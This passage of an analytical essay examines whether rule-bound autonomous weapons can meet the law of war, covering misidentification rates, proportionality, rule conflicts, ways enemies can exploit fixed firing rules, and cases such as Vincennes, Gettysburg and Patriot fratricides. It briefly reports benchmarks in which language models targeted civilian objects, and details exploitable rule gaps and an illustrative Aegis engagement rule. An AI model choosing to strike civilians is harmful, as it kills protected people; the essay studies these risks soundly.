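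A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. Of the 68 people flagged, an equally accurate second test would flag about 18 fighters and two or three civilians, so 88% would be fighters. A third independent test would raise this to 99%. In practice the errors often have the same cause. If a man carrying a length of pipe on his shoulder looks like a rifleman in one camera's image, he will probably look like one in the others.

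Where the software is used can matter more than how accurate it is. On a stretch of front line where 980 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the same software would flag 931 fighters and one civilian.

The law does not specify how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject treating the required certainty as a single threshold, partly because armies do not choose targets that way. A programmer could use several thresholds, for instance a lower one for a man aiming a rocket launcher at a bus than for a man standing in a market. But somebody would still have to choose each number, and the ICRC considers that such judgements cannot be reduced to numerical values.

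### What "excessive" compares

The rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit. The law does not state how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth, and two conscientious commanders could reach different answers from the same facts.

Armies can calculate part of one side of the comparison. For a collateral damage estimate, American planners work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments will reach, which buildings are within that distance, and how many people are likely to be inside at that time of day. Suppose 600 square metres of a block of flats lie within reach of a bomb, and the planners' tables assume three people per 100 square metres at night. They would expect 18 people there, and if they assumed the blast would kill a third of them, they would estimate six deaths. The estimate does not include people on a passing bus or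 the chance that the bomb misses its target.

The law covers more kinds of harm than the estimate does. According to the ICRC, attackers must also count indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee, even if it happens far away or much later. If a strike cuts the power to a hospital, patients who die the following week may count. But the wording of the rule protects only civilians, and lawyers debate whether it should also cover wounded fighters. If a drone attacks a machine-gunner with two unconscious comrades beside him, a program that counts only civilians would put the expected harm at zero.

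A commander then has to decide whether six deaths are too many. American forces have used a "non-combatant casualty value", a threshold for the number of expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses it to set limits on acceptable civilian harm in a benchmark of how language models choose targets. Software can check this threshold, so it suits a benchmark, but it isn't the legal test. If the value is 10, an attack expected to kill eight civilians to destroy a motorcycle stays below it, although almost any lawyer would call those deaths excessive. An attack expected to kill 12 might be lawful if it stopped a missile aimed at a city.

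Military advantage is harder to quantify than deaths. A bridge may have little military value today and a great deal tomorrow, because the army plans to attack there at dawn. Many states, including Britain, Germany and the United States, also assess the advantage of an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as when several loitering weapons destroy radars to open a way through an air-defence system. A program would therefore need information about the plan, including which of its own strikes belonged to it.

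*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a team of people and software and scores both military advantage and collateral damage. The team has an hour to plan how to disable an air-defence network without bombing it, at the risk of cutting civilian fibre links. It reaches a lawful balance at first, but this is fragile when uncertainty is high. The score for military advantage then drops below zero while collateral damage stays high, partly because the modellers made the advantage score depend on how much authority the software had, which is not what the law means by advantage. Anyone who turns advantage into a number has to make choices like this, and those choices can determine whether an attack goes ahead.

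In Arkin's collateral damage estimator, only the ceiling on harm concerns proportionality, and it reflects a judgement made before the flight. The search for a less harmful firing position is useful, but it belongs to the duty to take precautions. A ceiling set in advance may be good enough for a known target an hour away. It is less convincing on a long patrol, because the same convoy may carry ammunition to the front at noon and drive back empty at three.

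The newer work by Arkin and colleagues on readiness scores defines proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective requires, which differs from the legal test. The smallest bomb that can destroy a lorry would meet their definition even if 30 people were queuing for bread beside the lorry. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) stays closer to the law. It proposes weighing the threats that software detects against the risks of responding in the situation at hand, and says this will usually involve human control.

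### What counts as feasible

In the duty to take precautions, "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Waiting ten minutes may be feasible if a fighter is asleep but not if he is loading a mortar. Whether an army took enough precautions therefore depends on what else it could have done at that moment.

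Software can keep track of some of the alternatives. A drone has data on its fuel, its remaining weapons and the state of its radio link. A programmer could write a rule that requires the drone to look again from a different angle before it attacks if the target is not moving, there is fuel for another 15 minutes and no friendly unit is under fire. The drone could also broadcast a recorded warning and wait. If a commander has listed two bridges as equally useful to destroy, the software can choose the one with fewer people nearby, as the law requires. A drone can do all this without the haste that fear or lack of sleep can cause in a pilot.

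Other alternatives involve forces or weapons other than the drone. Infantry around the corner might be able to arrest the man, or a nearby aircraft might have a smaller missile. The ICRC holds that the duty includes precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If an ordinary drone would let an operator call off the strike when a child appears, the commander may be obliged to use that drone. An autonomous weapon cannot make this choice, because the commander made it by launching the weapon.

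The ICRC adds that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues while the attack is under way. It also says that a technical feature, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not meet the duty on its own. Other lawyers argue that the treaty rules on precautions do not require human judgement in the selection of targets. Protocol I leaves room for disagreement because it imposes these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which presumably means people, but doesn't forbid them from having a machine carry out some of the checks.

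### Soldiers, and stricter tests for machines

In 2012 Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous robots could not meet the standards of the law of war. That conclusion is too sweeping, because hardly any of these difficulties arise for a weapon that fires only at missiles over open sea. It is far more plausible for weapons used in towns, though soldiers misjudge people there too.

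Arkin makes this comparison in his chapter for the UN, citing a robot's freedom from fear and from the need to protect itself. He also cites the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. One likely cause was what psychologists call "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. A program that checked the recorded altitude before allowing fire might have prevented those deaths.

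The *Vincennes* case is a good argument for letting software veto a shot, but a weaker one for letting it choose whom to shoot. Arkin gives reasons why robots might do better than soldiers, but no error rates for soldiers. In 2017 he thought the technology was probably a decade or two away from use in battle.

A sentry who judged all 1,000 people and was right 95% of the time would accuse 49 civilians, just as the software would. But sentries usually judge only the few people who have done something suspicious. If half of those people are fighters, then at the same accuracy 95% of the sentries' accusations will be correct. Software is therefore much safer as a second check on someone a soldier already suspects than as a way of searching a crowd.

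A stronger reply to Human Rights Watch is that programmers can replace the law's terms with stricter conditions that sensors can test more easily.

| Legal term | A stricter condition for a machine | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Attack only people who are firing at friendly troops | Attacks on enemy soldiers who are resting or moving up |
| Surrender | Never fire at anyone with raised or empty hands | Protection against fighters who pretend to surrender |
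| Wounded | Never fire at anyone on the ground who is not shooting | Attacks on snipers who are lying in wait |
| Excessive harm | Never fire if a civilian or a building is within the weapon's reach | Attacks on enemies among houses |
| Feasible precautions | Always look twice, from different positions | Targets that escape in the meantime |

These conditions would keep a robot within the law in most cases, but not all. A civilian defending his home against looting soldiers from the robot's own side would count as firing at friendly troops. The robot could also miss a child behind a parked car. Pretending to surrender is a crime, but some fighters would do it once they learned that raised hands stopped the robots. The army would mostly lose equipment to this trick, unless its soldiers were relying on the robot for protection.

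Stricter conditions also make the weapon less useful, and an army that is losing ground will be tempted to relax them. A headquarters could lower the confidence threshold from 0.99 to 0.8 in an afternoon, much faster than it could persuade thousands of soldiers to be less careful about whom they shoot.

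## Why do written rules fail in situations nobody foresaw?

Even if engineers solved every problem of recognition, so that a robot could always tell a rifle from a broom and count the people in a house, its programmers would still have to decide what it should do with that information. The rules they write can go wrong in ways that better sensors cannot fix.

### Counting the cases

Singer's checklist for attacking a tank has four yes-or-no questions, which give 16 possible combinations of answers. The robot fires in only one of them. An officer could review all 16 in one short sitting.

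Each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible situations. Ten facts give 1,024 situations and twenty give 1,048,576. A military lawyer who spent one minute on each situation would need about 17 hours for ten facts and about nine working years for twenty. A team could share the work, but thirty facts would take more than 9,000 working years in total.

Rules shorten the job because a single ban on firing near civilians settles half of the million situations. A computer can check all of them for contradictions in seconds, but it cannot check whether each answer is the one the commander would have wanted. People therefore have to review a sample, plus any odd cases they can think of. Most of the million situations are impossible or routine, but nobody knows beforehand which ones the rules will handle badly.

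The million situations also include only those built from the listed facts. Suppose the crew of a T-80 has agreed by radio to defect and is driving towards friendly lines with its gun turned backwards. If no programmer thought of defection, the robot detects a T-80 in a free-fire zone with nobody else nearby, and fires. Lin and colleagues point out that officers already know that rules of engagement for people can't anticipate every situation as the context gets more complex, so much is left to the soldier's best judgement. Software needs some answer even in situations where a soldier's rules give none.

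A rule that everyone understands can also have several meanings once it is in code. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid of nine cells, with a rule against entering the centre cell. In the same runs, compliance was 65.5% if any part of the cube counted at any point on its path, and 97.8% if only the cube's middle counted, and only when the cube was at rest. "Within 200 metres of civilians" is just as ambiguous. A programmer could measure from the tank or from where the shell lands, and might or might not count a family whose car will be 150 metres away when the shell lands.

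### When two rules disagree

An armed robot that accompanies a squad might have the rules "never fire within 200 metres of civilians" and "protect your own unit under attack". If gunmen start shooting at the squad from a farmhouse while a family shelters in the yard, the rules conflict even though the robot has located everyone. What the robot does then depends on how the programmers ranked the rules.

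| Ranking | Two gunmen at the farmhouse | One stray shot from a crowded market |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians always come first | The robot holds fire and the squad fights alone | It holds fire |
| The unit always comes first | It fires and may kill the family | It fires into the market |
| The unit comes first only in serious danger | It fires and may kill the family | It holds fire, if it judges the danger correctly |
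| Neither comes first | It stops, or obeys whichever rule the code checks first | The same |

Arkin's governor uses the first ranking, because any prohibition that applies blocks the shot. This is the safest choice for the family, but it also protects every gunman near a house from the robot. Always putting the unit first would permit unlawful attacks, since the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply when soldiers are under fire.

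A programmer could instead have the robot compare expected deaths. If two soldiers will probably die without help and the robot's fire would probably kill one child, it fires. This treats a soldier's life and a child's life as equal, although Walzer and many others think soldiers should accept some risk to spare civilians. Weighting the lives differently would also be a moral decision, which someone would have to make before the robot set out.

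The American military had to rank two aims in Afghanistan, protecting its troops and avoiding civilian casualties. In May 2009, air strikes during a battle in Farah province killed at least two dozen civilians, or more than 100 according to Afghan authorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Afghan procedure faulted* reported that the US investigation concluded at least two strikes on buildings should not have been ordered. CENTCOM (2009), the US command responsible for the region, recommended keeping air support for troops in danger, but making it the priority to avoid civilian casualties when there was no direct or imminent threat.

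That is the third ranking in the table, and it depends on what counts as a threat. In August 2008, American and Afghan forces killed 33 civilians, including at least 12 children, in the village of Azizabad. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, CENTCOM found that the forces had acted in self-defence and within the rules of engagement. A robot with the same ranking could also kill civilians within its rules if its software applied the same idea of self-defence.

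Even a short list of rules can contain conflicts. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposes a set of rules for autonomous weapons. Read literally, one rule requires disarming a weapon that can no longer move, and the next requires destroying it. Destroying it could harm children who have gathered around it.

Waldner and colleagues anticipated one such conflict in their simulation. When a sign turned red, one rule required the robot, a cube, to enter the centre cell and another forbade it, so they added a rule that stopped the robot. This rule was in force at 1,311 steps of the obedient robot's runs, more often than any other rule they tallied. The obedient robot completed 66% of its tasks, while a version that ignored the rules completed nearly all of them. A military robot that stopped this way at the farmhouse would leave the squad under fire.

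### Exceptions to exceptions

Logicians have a tool for rules that usually hold. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) distinguishes three kinds:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. "If the target is a hospital ship, it is a ship" is strict.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. "If a man aims a rifle at the patrol, he may be attacked" is defeasible, because a stronger rule about surrender can override it.
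- A defeater only blocks a conclusion. A report that friendly special forces in local clothes are nearby does not prove that the man is a friend, but it is enough to stop the robot from treating him as an enemy.

A ranking settles which rule applies when two conflict. In the cube experiment, a green sign gave permission to enter the centre cell, and this permission outranked the ban on entering it. Programmers can also write a duty for a robot that has already broken a rule, such as a duty to leave the forbidden cell.

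A duty to leave is useful when rules change during a mission. Waldner and colleagues added a rule partway through each of 400 runs, and in 152 of them the cube was in the centre cell at the time. In 112 of these, it had entered with permission that the new rule withdrew. The duty to leave got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. A drone needs a similar rule in case its commander withdraws permission while it is diving at its target.

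The logic makes it easy to add an exception without rewriting everything else, but somebody still has to think of it. The man aiming at the patrol might be a shepherd shooting at a wild dog between him and the soldiers, or a hostage whose captors have forced him to hold an empty rifle. Exceptions also have exceptions, since a man with his hands up may be surrendering or may be holding a grenade.

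Lin and colleagues describe a robot that has to protect people and sees a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter. A programmer can add an exception for surgeons, but then needs another for an enemy wearing a surgeon's coat. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) finds the same problem in driverless cars. Engineers could keep adding and clarifying rules indefinitely, and a car that followed a ban on harming people literally might not leave the driveway.

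Rules that apply to one action at a time can also fail to prevent harm that several robots cause together. Lin and colleagues retell a puzzle by Asimov in which one robot places dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none of them can tell that it is helping to kill someone. In war, one drone might lawfully destroy a village's northern bridge while another destroys the southern one, leaving the villagers unable to escape the fighting.

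Armies usually learn from disasters which exceptions their rules lack. Type Investigations (2013) links strikes at Azizabad, Farah and, later, Kunduz to the tactical directives that followed them. Armies could correct robots' software in the same way, and each correction would reach every robot at once. Until then, every robot would make the same mistake, whereas some soldiers might notice that a case was unusual and refuse to fire.

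### An enemy who learns the rules

Enemies study an army's rules. Their fighters can learn what a robot ignores by watching it or by sending someone to test it, and the software will respond the same way until somebody changes it.

If a robot never fires within 200 metres of civilians, enemy fighters can protect themselves by staying within 200 metres of civilians. Fighters already use this tactic against human soldiers. CENTCOM blamed the insurgents at Azizabad for choosing fighting positions close to civilians. A fixed distance makes the tactic more reliable because fighters know exactly how close they need to be. The rule may then put civilians in more danger by giving fighters a reason to move closer to them.

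Feigned surrender works in a similar way. *Humanitarian Algorithms* has a weapon track, but not attack, a person who complies with a demand to surrender. Ten fighters could therefore keep ten drones busy by walking out with their hands up while the rest of their unit moved past. The army might respond by requiring people to lie face down for a minute. That would defeat the trick, but the robot might then kill a wounded man who was sincerely surrendering but could not lie down.

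Fighters could also paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry. A soldier might become suspicious when the same "ambulance" drove to a mortar position for the third time that morning. A rule that protects every vehicle with the emblem would let the lorry through, and removing the rule would put real ambulances at risk.

An enemy may even want the robot to fire. *Humanitarian Algorithms* includes a rule under which a robot responds to hostile action by attacking the aggressor or the aggressor's "supporting structures". A gunman could fire a few shots from a school roof and leave. If the robot then destroyed the school, the deaths of the children inside would win support for the gunman's cause.

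The people who operate the robot may also learn to exploit its rules. Article 36 (2022) describes how people who had already decided they wanted to strike some vehicles justified the strike. They identified weapons and "military aged males" on board, dismissed the possible presence of women and children, and described the vehicles' movements as tactical manoeuvring. A robot's operators could similarly supply the labels its rules require for a strike they already want.

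### Can any list of rules capture moral judgement?

Some philosophers think these failures are unavoidable because morality itself does not fit into rules. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this view to autonomous weapons in 2015. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out their argument in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
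2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

To get from here to an objection to the weapons, one has to add that decisions to kill in war require moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors draw on John McDowell for the claim that morality cannot be codified. McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code is, cases will turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement works from general principles at all. Pleasure, for instance, usually counts in favour of an action, but the pleasure a torturer gets from torture does not.

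One alternative to writing a rule for every case is to give a machine a single principle. Scientific American cites Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who held that ethical decisions are a kind of "moral arithmetic" in which we add up happiness and suffering. Lin and colleagues object that nobody can forecast all the consequences of an action, so the machine might still be calculating when it had to act. Mill himself thought no one could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions.

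Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, construct a situation in which one of two choices is clearly better, but a robot provably cannot work out which. The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They admit that the situation is artificial. A soldier probably couldn't work out the answer either, so the proof gives little reason to prefer soldiers over robots.

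Danaher mainly attacks the claim that a machine needs a written code, since machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from large numbers of examples. This is a good objection to using the argument against all autonomous weapons, but it does not help a rule-constrained weapon, whose permissions are by definition on a list. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also concludes that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

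Learned systems have not yet proved able to handle the situations that written rules miss. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 language models on American law-of-war manuals, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and found systematic failures. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, every model targeted some civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. These were general-purpose models, so a system trained for targeting might do better.

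A different objection is that good results may matter more than good judgement. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues concede that machines might make fewer errors of fact and execution, and that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection. They still think that someone who kills in war should act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot.

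I find error rates more persuasive than the appeal to reasons, as long as they are measured in the places where the weapon will fight. A 5% error rate on familiar cases is weak evidence of how the weapon would handle a defecting tank crew.

### Rules good enough for one job

Defenders of these weapons reply that the machines do not need a complete morality. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) stresses that they operate within narrow limits and take their goals from people. Its example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars in a set area. Lin and colleagues agree that designers may be able to foresee every option for a robot in a very limited context and program a suitable response. Even Sparrow grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics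 have usually admitted.

A weapon that hunts radars may need to check only three things: whether the signal matches an enemy radar, whether it comes from inside the permitted area, and whether the time limit has expired. Each answer is yes or no, so there are eight possible situations, few enough for anyone to review.

The reply fails if the place is more complicated than the weapon. The enemy decides where to put its radar and could put one on a hospital roof, and the Harpy's checklist would not include the hospital. A commander could also send a weapon designed for the open sea into a harbour full of ferries. The task stays narrow only while somebody checks that the surroundings still match what the programmers assumed.

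### "When unsure, hold fire and ask"

The usual remedy for gaps in the rules is to make the robot hold fire and ask a person whenever it is unsure. In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, the weapon carries out attacks that its rules explicitly allow, refuses those they forbid, and refers any that are merely "not forbidden" to a human operator. A situation that nobody foresaw should therefore reach a person.

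Since a robot need not protect itself, it can usually wait, and waiting could have saved lives in past wars. War on the Rocks quotes an American commander's review of the death of Naiz Mohamed, an Afghan civilian. A company commander had fired warning shots to test whether some local people were hostile. They neither fled nor threatened anyone, but he authorised lethal fire. The reviewer found that the company commander should have kept manoeuvring to confirm who they were, and saw no sign that this would have put his troops at unacceptable risk. A robot could have driven closer to check who they were.

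Waiting when unsure does more harm if the robot is protecting people. In 2009 insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops at Ganjgal. According to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, the artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and no more until the afternoon. A major told investigators that he had refused further requests because he did not know where friendly troops were, a village was close by, and the calls for fire were garbled or incomplete. These are sensible reasons for doubt. The inquiry rejected the troops' claim that a directive restricting artillery and air strikes was to blame, as *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) recounts. A robot that held fire whenever it was unsure might have left the same troops without support.

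A robot that asks its operator what to do also needs a communications link, which the enemy can jam before attacking. Fighters could create doubt on purpose, for example by mixing with refugees or using smoke, until the robots sent more requests than their operators could answer.

The most serious weakness is that a robot may not detect when it should be in doubt. With the defecting crew, the software correctly identifies a T-80 with 99% confidence, and it is also right about the zone and the absence of civilians. Its confidence scores measure how well it has answered the questions on its list, so they don't show when a question is missing. People have this problem too. All the information Ramos had on the ridge in Khowst pointed the same way, so a rule telling him to stop when in doubt would probably not have stopped him.

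Designers can add precautions that work even when the robot fails to detect its own uncertainty. In the cube experiment, the software's prediction of the cube's final position was off by an average of 3 centimetres, but in the worst 1% of pushes it was off by 19 centimetres or more, which is wider than a cell. The robot made no allowance for this error. When Waldner and colleagues made it keep an extra margin of 4 centimetres, the share of runs in which it stayed within the law rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. An army could likewise widen the distance its robots keep from civilians. A wider margin helps with measurement errors, but no margin would have saved the defecting crew. The main protection against facts that nobody thought to list is to keep the weapon away from places where they are likely to matter.

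## How have weapons with built-in engagement rules performed in war?

Air and missile defences have fired by pre-set rules for decades, usually in places where programmers can foresee most of what will appear. CNAS (2021) traces the history back to May 1943, when American aircraft began dropping the "Fido" torpedo, which steered towards the sound of German submarines. Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 pushed the US military to automate its air defences. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could fire on their own under a person's supervision, mostly to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that leave people no time to respond.

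### Writing rules for an Aegis warship

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), its main radar can track more than 100 objects at once. The crew controls how the system responds to them by typing in if-then rules called "doctrine statements". A statement can refer to an object's position, course and speed, and to whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. It can also refer to the object's reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. An invented statement against low-flying missiles might look like this:

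- IF the object is in the air
- AND it gives no friendly IFF reply
- AND it is flying faster than 250 metres a second
- AND it is lower than 100 metres
- AND its closest point of approach is less than 2 kilometres from the ship
- THEN engage it.

The closest point of approach is how near the object will come to the ship if it keeps to its course. It equals r × sin θ, where r is the object's present distance and θ (theta) is the angle between its course and a straight line to the ship. A missile 20 kilometres away and 3 degrees off that line will pass about 1 kilometre from the ship, which is within the 2-kilometre limit, so the rule applies. At 10 degrees it will pass about 3.5 kilometres away, and the ship will not fire, even if the missile is heading for a tanker nearby. The person who sets the limit therefore decides whether the ship will protect the tanker.

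Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes how crews prepare these statements. Before a deployment they obtain the characteristics of the weapons they are likely to meet, and they should update the statements when the ship moves to another region. Aegis can then detect and classify an object, choose a weapon and launch without human help. The Navy chooses instead to build a human decision into the statements, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch physically disables the missile launchers.

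Officers who had operated Aegis gave Montgomery two reasons for not letting it fire alone. They believe that a decision to kill belongs to the ship's commanding officer, and they don't trust the system enough. Many operators do not fully understand how the statements interact, and near a coast or in turbulent air a radar can miss real objects or show ones that don't exist.

Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this caution could get a ship sunk. She imagines the destroyer USS *Nitze* sailing past a Chinese-held reef with its launchers locked when missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound. The crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact. Her warning is fair for a real attack, but a ship on automatic in the same waters might one day fire at a patrol aircraft that wrongly matched its rules for a missile. She acknowledges that an accidental shot there could escalate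 into a conflict.

### When the crew decides

Officers made the decision to fire when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. The airliner was sending a civilian IFF code, but an operator reported a military one, probably because his equipment was still picking up replies from aircraft at the airport. The crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter and broadcast warnings, but nobody answered. When the captain authorised the shot, operators were wrongly reporting that the airliner was descending and was below 8,000 feet. The Aegis radar showed it at about 12,000 feet.

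The Navy's investigators concluded that Aegis had worked properly. Critics later blamed its displays, which gave altitude as a number, so operators under stress had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Pre-set rules might or might not have saved the airliner. Under the invented missile statement, Aegis would have held fire, because the aircraft was much too high and, at about 195 metres a second, too slow. But suppose the crew had written a statement against fighters that covered any aircraft that sent no friendly military code, took off from an airfield that fighters use, headed for the ship and ignored warnings. Flight 655 met all of those conditions. Automation would have prevented the misreading of altitude, but the result would still have depended on how broadly the rules described the enemy.

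The crew of a cruiser of the same class made a similar mistake 36 years later. Early on 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from drones and cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, recounts how the cruiser's crew mistook an F/A-18 coming in to land on the carrier for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both people aboard ejected and were rescued. The crew then fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

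The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it was not working that night. The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions kept dropping out. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen.

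U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but that commanders realised what was happening too late to use it.

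The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". He had information that should have stopped him, but he had largely lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy insists on a human decision to fire, but that decision was a weak check on the equipment because the captain depended on the same equipment for much of his information. The Navy later found that the fault affecting IFF was present on more than one ship, and it spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis's deficiencies.

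### A gun with five seconds to fire

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. Its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. If all three are true and the gun is in automatic mode, it fires up to 75 rounds a second while its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds and corrects the aim. It has no identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds, so the crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic.

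Leaving an automatic defense off can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The frigate's Phalanx, a gun that can automatically fire at incoming missiles, was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died.

Leaving a Phalanx gun on automatic caused trouble on 25 February 1991, when Iraq fired a missile at ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, locked on to the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed nobody. The gun's firing criteria described its target but apparently took no account of a friendly ship in the line of fire.

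In a June 1996 exercise, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* to shoot at when the ship's Phalanx gun locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The gun followed its rules, since the A-6 was a fast object coming closer.

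The Phalanx has also worked as intended. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used it to destroy a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. Too few combat engagements are publicly known to calculate a meaningful success rate.

### Patriot's clock

The US Army's Patriot missile battery began as a defence against aircraft and was later also used against ballistic missiles. On the day of the *Missouri* incident, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

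The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, traced this to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one-tenth has no exact value in binary, so the software cut it off after 24 digits and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth. After 100 hours of continuous running it had counted 3.6 million tenths:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

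A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar detected the missile, but the software then searched for it in the wrong part of the sky, found nothing and stopped tracking it.

The designers had expected batteries to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place, and the error hardly matters over so short a time. This battery had been running far longer, though its rules for engaging Scuds were sound. Israel had warned the Army about the error two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

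### Two friendly aircraft and nine missiles

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot worked much better against missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and destroyed all nine. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted eight successes and a probable ninth. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* objects that the Army did not fully explain why the batteries never engaged several other Iraqi missiles.

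Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield near the battery fitted them. The Tornado gave no IFF reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself against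 anti-radiation missiles, and the crew fired.

The crew followed the rules, and the inquiry blamed the rules themselves, along with training and planning. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the battery could have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about the air traffic around them. The inquiry used "autonomous" to describe the battery's isolation; a person still decided to launch.

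Perhaps the most important finding is that the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

On 2 April a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written a history of autonomous weapons, the crew had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, apparently without realising that the system was set to fire automatically, and it launched.

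Pilots' trust in Patriot batteries broke down too. Two days after the Tornado's loss, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The Defense Science Board lists a US aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery it mistook for an enemy one.

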